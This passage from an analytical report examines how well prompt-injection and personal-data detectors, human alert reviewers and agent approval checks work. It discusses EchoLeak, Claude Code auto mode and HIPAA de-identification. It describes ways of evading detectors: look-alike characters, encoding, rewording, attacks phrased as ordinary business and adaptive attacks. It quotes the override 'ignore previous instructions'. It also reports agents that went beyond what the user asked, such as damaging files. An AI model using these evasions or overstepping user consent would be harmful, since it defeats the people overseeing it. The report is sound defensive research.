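People may miss even rarer targets much more often. Mitroff and Biggs used millions of searches from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare items were different objects from the common ones, so some may have been harder to see. If the effect carries over to alerts, it matters a great deal, because even 0.15% is 15 times the base rate of one in 10,000 used in the calculations.

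Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, applied the idea to email attacks and called it the "prevalence paradox". A filter that removes most malicious messages leaves few for the reader to see, and a reader who almost never sees an attack is more likely to miss one. Sawyer and Hancock also considered whether someone could create this condition on purpose, targeting the human operator instead of the filter.

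### A higher threshold in the reviewer's head

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Most compared tasks in which 2% to 5% of images had a target to tasks in which about half did. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell images with targets from images without them did not change consistently.

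A reviewer in this state resembles a detector with a raised threshold. Suppose alerts vary in how suspicious they look, and real attacks average two standard deviations above harmless ones. A reviewer who sets the threshold halfway between the two averages misses 16% of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 16% of the harmless alerts. If the threshold moves up by half a standard deviation, misses rise to 31% and false alarms fall to 7%. When attacks are rare, the higher threshold reduces total mistakes, so it does harm only if a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

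Laboratory studies may exaggerate the shift. In many of them, participants learn after every image whether they were right, and when targets are rare, they mostly learn that "nothing there" was correct. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies with such feedback, and they describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells where the effect appeared only with feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people began to count more things as targets instead. Alert reviewers rarely learn about their misses, so laboratory miss rates may not apply to them. This concern applies less to the mammography result, because radiologists do not get the answer after each image either.

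The published effect may also be larger than the true effect. The smallest studies reported the biggest shifts, which can happen when journals reject small studies with weak results. Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

Some misses have simpler causes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who repeatedly answer "absent" can start giving that answer before they finish looking. This could easily happen with an alert that takes one click to dismiss. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

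Remedies for people's tendency to miss rare targets have a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback raised detection, and they raised false alarms too. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success by mixing in known targets and telling people afterwards whether they had found them, but the benefit was mostly limited to the kinds of target they had added. A company could similarly plant fake attacks in its alert queue. If Becker and colleagues' result holds there, fakes that say "ignore previous instructions" would do little to help reviewers notice an injected payment request in ordinary wording.

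### Approving what a coding agent does

Many coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, ask for approval before each risky step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because an attentive user would approve 99% of the commands if 99% were harmless.

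Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers did coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session, one request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

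The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, but it may also arise because testers who click through requests quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth. Anthropic reports the testers' recall but not their false-positive rate, which is how often they refused harmless commands.

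If reviewers in the million-input example caught only 13.6% of the flagged injections, the system would be justified only if a miss cost at least about 820 times as much as a false alarm. With automatic blocking, the threshold is 111 times.

Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that the approval step contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not make the consequences clear, and some reports had both problems. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command runs whatever code is in that file. The paper examined only reports of damage, so it cannot show how often approval works.

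*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. A tool that learns from past approvals could therefore give an agent more freedom than the user wants.

### When fewer alerts help

Reducing the number of alerts gives reviewers more time for each one, but the effect on misses depends on which alerts are removed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" buttons reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do. SOCs face a similar problem when they add exceptions to a rule to silence false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes how such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An exception written for harmless software could later hide an attack.

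*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated different approval policies for agents and concluded that making fewer requests helps only if the remaining ones are those that matter. The simulation assumed fatigue rather than measuring it. Each simulated request made the next approval more likely, and the ranking of the policies changed with the assumed strength of that effect.

Grouping related alerts is one way to give reviewers fewer items to check without deleting any alerts. The 1,100 alerts from the Illinois intrusion could have been grouped into a single case about one server. For coding agents, the equivalent is approving a plan instead of each command. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But people also reject plans because they dislike the approach, so the 39% does not measure attention to danger.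 Grouping also makes each wrong dismissal more serious, because it discards every alert in the group.

Ranking keeps every alert and changes the order in which people read them. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues tested ranking on eight collections of alerts in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026). Their program gives an alert a higher score if its rule is rated severe, if the same machine has just produced many alerts or many different kinds, or if the alert is rare or irregular. For each collection they tested, they set the weight of each factor using the other seven.

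| Collection | Real alerts | False alerts | Real alerts in the top 10%, combined ranking | Real alerts in the top 10%, severity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIT-ADS Suricata | 44 | 9,142 | 43 | 28.6 |
| DEDALE Sigma | 51 | 1,768 | 50 | 7.7 |

The severity figures are averages because many alerts have the same severity. In the first collection, an analyst who read only the top tenth of alerts would see 43 of the 44 real ones, and precision would rise from 0.5% to 4.7%. The analyst would still read about 20 false alerts for each real one. If the low-prevalence effect applies here, the higher share of real alerts should also make the analyst less likely to miss them.

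Uetz and colleagues tested the ranking without any analysts, so its effect on fatigue is an assumption. Only one of the eight collections contains normal activity from a real company. Their best version also waits half an hour to record what else happens on the machine, which is too slow for an agent about to send an email. An attacker who knows the method could spread an attack over several hours to keep the scores low.

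Another reason the method may suit LLM traffic less well is that, on average, about two-thirds of the weight went to the number and variety of alerts on one machine. A Social Security number in a chat message or a prompt injection in one email may set off only a single alert, which would rank low.

The evidence conflicts on whether rarity helps identify true attacks. Yang and colleagues found that unusual patterns could help separate true attacks from other alerts, but rarity alone did no better than chance in tests by Uetz and colleagues. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) adds that rankings based on frequency can miss attackers who use ordinary system commands. Such rankings could also miss an injection that asks an agent to make a normal-looking payment.

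Reducing or reordering alerts does not help with attacks that raise no alert. Yang and colleagues matched 11 successful attacks with the Illinois data, and network alerts could not have revealed four of them.

### Letting software decide

Automated triage removes most alerts from human review. Roelofs (2024) reports that, at a company with more than 50,000 employees, a model combining signals from several detectors found all 592 known attacks with two false positives. The evaluation could not count undiscovered attacks as misses.

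Auto mode, which Anthropic built to replace most of Claude Code's approval requests, uses an LLM to check actions. A fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision on each action and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. It measured misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data.

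| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real excessive actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but, like any second check, let more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true rate behind the 17% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Some of those cases were included because an employee had refused them, so they cannot show whether the model would catch actions that people overlook.

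In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly decided the user had agreed to it. A user who asks the model to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic also made each false alarm less disruptive. A blocked agent receives the reason and usually finds another approach, and a person steps in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This matters in long sessions. Even at a false-block rate of 0.4%, 55% of sessions with 200 checked actions would have at least one false block if errors were independent.

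In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 that it let through. If their errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16. Adding a tester to auto mode would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

Results from real use also favour auto mode, but less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Another model graded the harm, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison.

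LLM triage has done worse on rarer targets. In Nakibly and Babo's search of GitHub, two LLMs in sequence still left about five harmless posts for every real one. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems. Its experiment tested people clicking through a stream of routine requests, so the 13.6% is weak evidence of how well someone would review one important change with enough time to read it.

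## Tests with inputs written to avoid detection

Most of the recall figures so far come from attacks whose writers were not trying to evade the tested detector. An attacker can keep changing a text until the detector no longer matches it, so recall also depends on the attacker's effort.

### Why matching has a limit

A regex or keyword rule matches a set of strings, but an LLM responds to what a text means, and people can express the same meaning in far more strings than anyone can list. The table shows ways to change a text that a capable model will still understand.

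| Change | Why the match fails | What could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling or look-alike characters | The program compares character codes, not shapes | Converting the characters back first |
| Encoding | The listed words appear only after decoding | Decoding first, if the program recognises the encoding |
| Another language | None of the listed words appear | Translation, or a list for each language |
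| Rewording | Different words make the same request | A longer list or a learned classifier |
| A request phrased as ordinary business | No wording marks it as hostile | Facts from outside the text, such as who sent it |

People also write personal data in altered forms, often without meaning to deceive. In *REDACT*, Presidio found only 2% of partial mentions and 7% of obfuscated ones.

Requests phrased as ordinary business are the hardest to detect. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that outside researchers reported to the company. It reads like a follow-up to a restructuring meeting and includes, among routine tasks, an instruction for the recipient's AI assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user gave the assistant one particular request.

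According to OpenAI, filters that classify incoming text usually miss such attacks, because they would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. The same email could be legitimate if the compliance system were real. A learned classifier that reads only the email therefore has the same problem as a regex.

Looser matching catches some reworded attacks but also causes more false alarms. Munirathinam added a detector to his regexes that counts near-synonyms as partial matches. This raised the number of attacks caught in the Deepset collection from 1 to 14 out of 60, though most still got through. False alarms on NotInject's 339 harmless prompts rose from 3 to 13.

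Across three benchmarks, including InjecAgent, with 8,276 attacks in total, the regexes alone caught about 92% of explicit overrides but only 35% to 45% of subtler injections.

### A test with 405 disguised attacks

PIDS-Bench includes 405 attacks disguised by replacing letters with numbers or symbols, using look-alike letters from other alphabets, or adding invisible characters. Among the classifiers that Shire and Kim trained, DistilBERT caught 98.8% of these attacks, DeBERTa-v3 caught 98.7% and the word-weight classifier caught 96.5%. Detection rates varied much more among the ready-made detectors.

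| Detector | Recall, ordinary test | Recall, disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 97.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 85.8% | 90.6% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42.0% | 48.4% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.9% | 32.4% |

PromptGuard 2 missed two-thirds of the disguised attacks and almost as large a share of the attacks in the ordinary test. The other three detectors did better on the disguised attacks than on the ordinary ones, perhaps because the underlying requests were easier to recognise. Shire and Kim do not report recall on the same 405 attacks without their disguises, so the test does not isolate the effect of the disguises. They also give no result for their keyword and regex rules on this set.

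The near-perfect scores apply only to disguises the classifiers had seen in training, where all three kinds were applied to other prompts. Shire and Kim say the set does not measure robustness to new forms of evasion, and leave rewording and multi-step encoding to future work.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) shows how much recall can drop on unfamiliar attacks. Its classifier caught every attack of two types that were in its training data, but its accuracy and F1 imply that it caught only about 65% of all the attacks in the test, which included types withheld from training. Its F1 was 77.9%, lower than the 79.5% it would have scored by flagging every input. The comparison with PIDS-Bench is indirect because the withheld attacks were different kinds of injection, rather than familiar kinds disguised in new ways.

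The disguised set also contains no harmless text, so a classifier could score well on it by flagging anything with invisible characters, even though Persian spelling and many emoji use them legitimately.

### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker studies the detector, or watches what it blocks, and rewrites the attack to evade it. Recall measured on fixed attacks, which stay the same whatever the detector, is therefore an upper bound on recall against an adaptive attacker.

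*Passing the Test You Trained On* notes that its false-alarm results, unlike its detection rates, do not depend on the attacker. This is true of ordinary tool outputs, but an outsider who only wants to disrupt an agent could put a suspicious phrase where the agent will read it, which would make the detector stop the task.

Munirathinam tested his own tool against attacks adapted to individual detectors. His synonym-matching detector caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none of the 20 once the attacker used knowledge of its word table. Another detector, which looks for a change of writing style within a text, went from catching all the attacks to catching none after the attacker adapted to it, but his full set of detectors still caught all 20. This suggests that combining different methods helps, although the attacker had adapted to only one of them. With only 20 attacks, the full set's true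 recall could also be as low as 86%.

Researchers have also tested adaptive attacks on language models with no separate detector. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports tests of a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AgentDojo benchmark. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks using some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on other office tasks, where the best succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings.

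People can also find weaknesses in more recent models if they try often enough. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others. These results show how much a test with fixed attacks can underestimate a determined attacker, though they do not measure any detector's recall.

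Each new wording gives an attacker another chance to get past a detector. The regexes that caught 97.8% of the LLMail-Inject attacks missed 2.2%. If each new wording had an independent 2.2% chance of passing, an attacker who tried 50 would have a 67% chance of getting at least one through. If the rules are open source, the attacker can test wordings privately, so those attempts don't appear in the operator's logs.

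### Cleaning the text before matching

Operators can undo some disguises by normalising text, which means converting different versions of a character to one standard form. Unicode, the system that gives each character a code, has standard rules for this, but they do not turn a Cyrillic letter into the Latin letter it resembles, because the two are separate letters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* describes a fuller process that uses a table to replace look-alikes, standardises punctuation and accents, and removes invisible characters and extra spaces.

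The clearest measurements come from detectors of AI-written text, which are attacked with the same character tricks. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), invisible characters raised one detector's false-positive rate on human writing to 98.5%, and cleaning the text brought it back to 1.0%. Cleaning also restored detection of AI text with look-alike letters to 86–104% of its original level, but to only 16–91% when the attack had also swapped words.

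Unicode's full list of look-alike characters removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for a short hand-picked table, but it did not restore detection and it raised false accusations for four of the nine detectors. The full list also treats some ordinary characters as look-alikes, such as the digit 1 and the letter l. A personal-data detector that applied the list before searching for phone numbers could turn digits into letters and miss undisguised numbers.

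*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) tested normalisation on injections in web content and found that it added less than 0.5% to processing time. Normalisation mainly reduced attacks that used invisible characters, and could miss look-alike characters inside blocks of code.

Developers of learned classifiers should normalise the text they scan but not the text they train on. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) found that cleaning the training data removed the disguised examples the model needed to learn from.

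Detectors can also match smaller pieces of text. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) trained a simple classifier on overlapping runs of three to five characters, some of which often survive when someone alters a word. It ran in under a millisecond and caught 96% of injections in a test of 524 texts. The published scores imply 31 false alarms on 276 harmless texts, or 11%. The classifier still had trouble with quoted attacks, as keyword rules do.

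### How observed injections are phrased

These limits would matter less if real attackers rarely tried to avoid detection. Google's researchers called the attacks they found on the web relatively unsophisticated, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*. Khodayari and colleagues found that a few recurring templates account for most of the injections in their web scan.

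*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives figures from the company's own monitoring. It classifies the injections by how attackers tried to persuade the model or hide the command.

| Method | Share of observed injections |
|---|---|
| Social engineering | 85.2% |
| JSON or other code-like syntax | 7.0% |
| Instructions in several languages | 2.1% |
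| Commands split into pieces | 1.8% |
| Garbled text | 1.8% |

Any injections classified mainly by look-alike or invisible characters, which normalisation is best at removing, must be in the remaining 2.1%. By these figures, normalising text would help a detector catch few of the injections that Unit 42 observed.

Unit 42 uses "social engineering" for any appeal to authority or urgency, including claims to have switched the model into a special mode. It also gives that label to a plain command to ignore all previous instructions and repeat a nonsense word. The 85.2% therefore does not mean that most injections read like ordinary business. A keyword rule could match many of these texts, but the published categories do not show how many.

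Many of the people who wrote injections were hiding them from human readers instead of from software. About 38% of the injections were in plain view, while others were in the page's code or in text that the page's styling made invisible. A regex that reads the same text as the model can still match injections hidden in these ways.

One fraudulent advertisement contained 24 injection attempts, with the same message hidden in different ways. If a filter blocks the whole page after one match, the extra copies give it more chances to catch the attack. If it removes only the matching text and passes on the rest, any copy it misses still reaches the model.

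Unit 42 does not report how many injections it counted, and its figures cover only those it detected. Other monitoring is more clearly biased towards crude attacks. The security company Forcepoint finds injections by searching for phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions", according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The web scan by Khodayari and colleagues has the same bias.

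In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), a regex baseline caught 68.8% of attacks and flagged 12.9% of harmless texts, while ProtectAI's classifier caught 88.8% and flagged 7.0%. At one injection per 10,000 inputs, blocking with those regexes would be worthwhile only if a miss did about 1,900 times as much harm as a false alarm. Using them to log suspicious text, or to choose which texts a slower detector checks, would be easier to justify.

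### Are the missed attacks the costly ones?

The earlier cost rule uses one average cost for all misses, which can be badly misleading if the detector catches attacks that do little damage and misses those that do a lot. In the million-input example, the detector catches 90 of 100 injections a day and raises 9,999 false alarms. Suppose 95 of the injections are crude and do $100 of damage each, while five are tailored to the service and do $10,000 each. The average is $595, far above the $111 needed to justify blocking when a false alarm costs $1. If all 90 injections caught are crude, however, blocking prevents $9,000 of damage a day, which is less than the $9,999 cost of the false alarms.

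But if all 90 injections caught are crude, blocking them prevents only $9,000 of the $59,500 in damage, while the false alarms cost $9,999, so the company would lose money by using the detector. Its recall is 90% when measured by number of attacks but only 15% when measured by damage.

One reason to expect this pattern is that attackers who stand to gain more can justify spending more time on the wording. Another is that, according to OpenAI, the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which input filters usually miss. However, OpenAI gives no counts and says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses.

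In contrast, Munirathinam's regexes caught about 99% of attempts to steal data, which can be among the most damaging attacks. This shows that a damaging attack can be easy to match. But the benchmark attacks were fixed, so the result doesn't show that matching would stay easy once attackers knew the rules.

A crude attack can also be meant to do serious harm. Unit 42 reports that 14.2% of injections were meant to destroy data, which it rates as critical, and 28.6% were meant only to make the model produce irrelevant output. These ratings reflect the attacker's aim, and a command to delete a database does nothing if the agent cannot access one. Unit 42 does not break down phrasing by severity, so its figures do not show whether the harmful injections were harder to detect.

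A test could report recall separately for each kind of harm. NIST did this with success rates for attacks on models, using five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57%, but the rates for individual tasks differed widely. Attacks that ran a malicious script often succeeded and were highly damaging. Attempts to steal a large amount of data succeeded less often but could still do great harm.

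Operators can also limit the damage from attacks that a filter misses. OpenAI checks whether ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. If so, the system shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to try another way. Because the check depends on the agent's next action, it can work even when nothing in the attacker's text looks suspicious.

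## Product documents, rules and incidents: what a clean scan is taken to prove

A company that runs a detector acts on clean results as well as flags. For example, it sends a résumé to the model provider or lets an agent read an email because the scan found nothing.

When prompt injections are rare, a detector that never flags anything can have higher accuracy than one that catches most of them. If one input in 10,000 is an injection, the detector that flags nothing is right 99.99% of the time. The detector in the million-input example, which catches 90% of injections and flags 1% of harmless inputs, is right 99.0% of the time, because its false alarms far outnumber the injections.

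### How much a clean result lowers the odds

A more useful measure is how far a clean result lowers the odds that an input is a real case. With p for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate, as before:

odds that an unflagged input is real = p/(1 − p) × (1 − R)/(1 − F)

A clean result from a detector with 90% recall divides the odds of an injection by at most ten. The table gives the formula's results for that detector, for one that never flags anything, and for the keyword rules in PIDS-Bench, which caught 3.5% of ordinary injections.

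| Base rate | Detector | Chance that an unflagged input is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Never flags anything | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Recall 3.5%, no false alarms | 1 in 10,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Recall 90%, false-positive rate 1% | 1 in 99,000 |
| 1 in 10 | Never flags anything | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 10 | Recall 90%, false-positive rate 1% | 1 in 90 |

At the lower base rate, the useless detector's clean results are correct 99.990% of the time and the good detector's 99.999%. A vendor could round both figures to 100% in a sales brochure. At the higher base rate, which is closer to the rate of personal data in support tickets, one in 90 tickets marked clean still contains personal data.

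A log without alerts is just as hard to interpret. If misses are independent, the keyword rules have a 5% chance of flagging none of 84 injections, so a month without alerts could still include dozens of attacks. With two injections, a detector with 90% recall has only a 1% chance of missing both. But misses are not independent if an attacker finds one wording that evades the detector and keeps sending it.

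### From missed values to leaking documents

For personal data, the question is often whether a whole document is clean. If a document contains k values and the detector finds each one independently with probability R, the detector misses at least one with probability 1 − R^k. At 99% recall, it misses at least one value in 8.6% of documents that contain nine.

| Recall per value | Documents that leak, 3 values each | 9 values | 30 values |
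|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| 99% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 26% |
| 95% | 14% | 37% | 79% |
| 90% | 27% | 61% | 96% |

To keep leaks below 1% of nine-value documents, a detector needs a recall of about 99.89% per value.

Real misses may be concentrated in a few documents or spread across many. At 99% recall, the detector misses an average of nine values per 100 documents. If those misses fall in nine different documents, 9% of the documents leak, but if they all fall in one, only 1% leak, though every value in that document is exposed. The formula's 8.6% is therefore close to the worst case. At lower recall, the formula can be far too optimistic. It gives 65% for the regex design in the résumé study, where every document leaked because the regexes always missed the same value.

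### What the makers publish

Microsoft's *Presidio* home page warns that automated detection isn't guaranteed to find all sensitive information, so users need additional systems and protections. The warning is accurate but gives no numbers, so a reader could take it for a routine disclaimer about rare failures. In *REDACT*, Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive items.

Cloudflare's guides give advice on settings but no error rates. Cloudflare says in its guide to injection detection that blocking below a score of 30 is a good balance for most applications. A customer who chooses that setting could believe someone had measured the balance on similar traffic.

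Two of the sample rules in that guide reduce false alarms but miss more attacks. One blocks a suspicious prompt only if the request also seems to come from a bot, so an attack typed by a person gets through. The other blocks a suspicious prompt only if the prompt also contains personal data, which Cloudflare describes as a sign that the sender is trying to extract such data. The rule would not block an attacker who asks for customers' phone numbers without including one.

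The personal-data scan also covers less than a customer might assume. According to Cloudflare, the AI-based scan runs only on endpoints the customer has labelled as receiving LLM prompts. A custom regex checks only part of each request, and how much it checks depends on the customer's plan, so an employee number near the end of a long document may not be flagged. The guide's pattern for employee numbers, `EMP-[0-9]{6}`, would also miss "EMP 482910", which has a space instead of a hyphen.

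OpenAI does publish error rates for one of its guardrails, which uses an LLM to check whether an agent's tool calls and their outputs fit the user's request. The *Prompt Injection Detection* page lists, for the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, a recall of 98.6% at a false-positive rate of 1% and a precision of 100% at a recall of 95%.

These figures come from 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of them containing a misaligned action. A precision of 100% means there were no false alarms on the 500 harmless conversations, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, if one conversation in 10,000 contained an attack, precision could be as low as 1.6%, so nearly all flags could be false even if the synthetic conversations were perfectly realistic.

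The recall figure is narrower than the page's title suggests. In one test conversation, the user asks for a meeting and the agent also looks up bank accounts. An injection that led the agent to take an action closely related to the request might be harder to catch, because OpenAI designed the check to ignore related actions that help with the user's goal. OpenAI also gives no recall or false-positive rate for the 0.7 threshold in its sample configuration, so a customer who copies that configuration does not know which published figures apply.

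A different model can give a very different result. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family, has an AUC of 0.943, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate is zero. Judging by its precision figures, it catches at least 80% of the misaligned actions at a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. Seven or eight harmless conversations probably share its highest score with most of the misaligned actions, so any threshold that excludes those conversations flags nothing.

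A pass can be even less informative in DataRobot's *PII Leakage* test, which uses regexes to search an agent's answer for email addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers, card numbers and IP addresses. If it finds none, it scores the answer 1.0 and gives the reason "no PII detected". An answer reading "Maria Keller of 14 Mill Lane has epilepsy" would pass. DataRobot says in the documentation that the regexes miss names and addresses, but someone who sees only the score would not know this.

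The source code has two further gaps. A tester can choose which types of PII to look for, but the program skips any type it does not recognise as long as it recognises at least one. If a tester asks for email addresses and names, the program searches only for email addresses, and an answer that contains names but no email addresses still receives "no PII detected". An empty answer also scores 1.0, so an agent that fails to reply can appear to protect privacy perfectly.

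### What HIPAA requires

A clean scan matters most when a company uses it to decide that text is no longer personal data. In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) limits what health care providers, insurers and their contractors may do with patient information. Those limits end once an organisation has de-identified the information. Guidance from HHS, the US health department, describes two ways to de-identify it.

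Under the Safe Harbor method, the organisation must remove 18 types of identifier belonging to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members. These include names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, most places smaller than a state, and every date connected with the patient that is more specific than a year. The last type is any other unique number, characteristic or code. The rule covers free text as well as database fields. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

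An organisation may use a detector to remove the 18 types of identifier listed in HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule, but it does not meet the rule if any of them remain. At 99% recall, about one in twelve records that started with nine listed identifiers would still contain at least one. DataRobot's regexes cover four of the 18 types and part of a fifth, account numbers. Cloudflare's advice that a support chatbot can ignore names and dates is sensible for blocking prompts, but a company that applied it to patient records would not meet Safe Harbor.

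Some of HIPAA's requirements are hard to write as patterns. Initials and the last four digits of a Social Security number must be removed, but Presidio missed almost all such partial mentions in *REDACT*. HHS gives the example of a note that identifies a patient without a name or number, by describing them as the executive vice president of the state university. HIPAA does not generally require the removal of doctors' names, so a detector that redacts every name may remove more than necessary.

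The second method, Expert Determination, leaves more room for a detector with known error rates. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must find that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone is very small, and must document the analysis. HHS sets no numerical limit for this risk, and warns that an assessment of one dataset may not apply to another, or to the same dataset in a different environment. Recall measured on the organisation's own records could support the expert's finding but would not be enough alone, because a record can identify someone even after a detector has found every name. HHS cites an estimate that the combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents.

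### Pseudonymous and anonymous data in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has no list of identifiers to remove. Data is anonymous, and outside the regulation, only if nobody could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Data is pseudonymised if linking it to a person requires additional information that the company keeps separately, such as a table that matches placeholders to names. Pseudonymised data remains personal data for the company that holds that information. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone.

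The company running Yashwant and colleagues' résumé service would hold pseudonymised data at best, because the service can restore the names behind its placeholders. A model provider that never receives the table linking placeholders to names might benefit from the court's ruling, but not for a résumé in which the detector missed the applicant's name. An unusual career could also identify an applicant after all names and numbers are removed. A clean scan is relevant evidence in both cases, but it is not enough to establish that the data is anonymous.

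### What OWASP recommends

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, cannot make rules, but many developers follow its advice. Its *2. Input threats* treats filtering as one of seven layers of protection against prompt injection. The others are training and instructing the model to resist manipulation, asking people to approve critical actions, checking automatically for suspicious behaviour, and three increasingly strict ways of limiting an agent's permissions.

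OWASP says that detection carries a substantial risk of both false positives and false negatives. It tells developers to measure each detector's miss rate against adversarial inputs in every language they support, and to assume that some injections will still succeed. Filtering does not replace access control, rate limits or monitoring, so a company that only installs a detector has followed just part of the advice on one layer of defense.

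OWASP recommends that an agent have no more than two of these in one session: exposure to untrusted text, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside world. If a task requires all three, a person should supervise it. This restriction doesn't depend on a detector, so it still applies when a filter finds nothing wrong with the text.

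Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP again ranked prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of LLM risks. If OWASP had counted only recorded incidents, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to stop injections, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but incident databases are also detectors with unknown recall, and they would record similarly few attacks if few attackers tried or if victims did not notice.

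### Incidents behind a working filter

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make it leak confidential data to an outside server without the employee clicking on anything. The flaw became known as EchoLeak. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft already had a classifier to detect prompt injections, a filter that removed external links from Copilot's answers, and a restriction on the sites from which an answer could load images. The classifier would have caught an email that openly told Copilot to ignore its instructions, but it missed this one, and the other two safeguards also failed.

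Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June as CVE-2025-32711. It knew of no attacks on customers. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes that score to Microsoft and adds that the US National Vulnerability Database rated the flaw 7.5.

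Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection used to extract data from a production AI system, but the only people known to have used it that way are the researchers who discovered it. The case proves that a serious attack can pass the classifier, but it doesn't show how often that happens, because nobody has published how many other attacks the classifier stopped.

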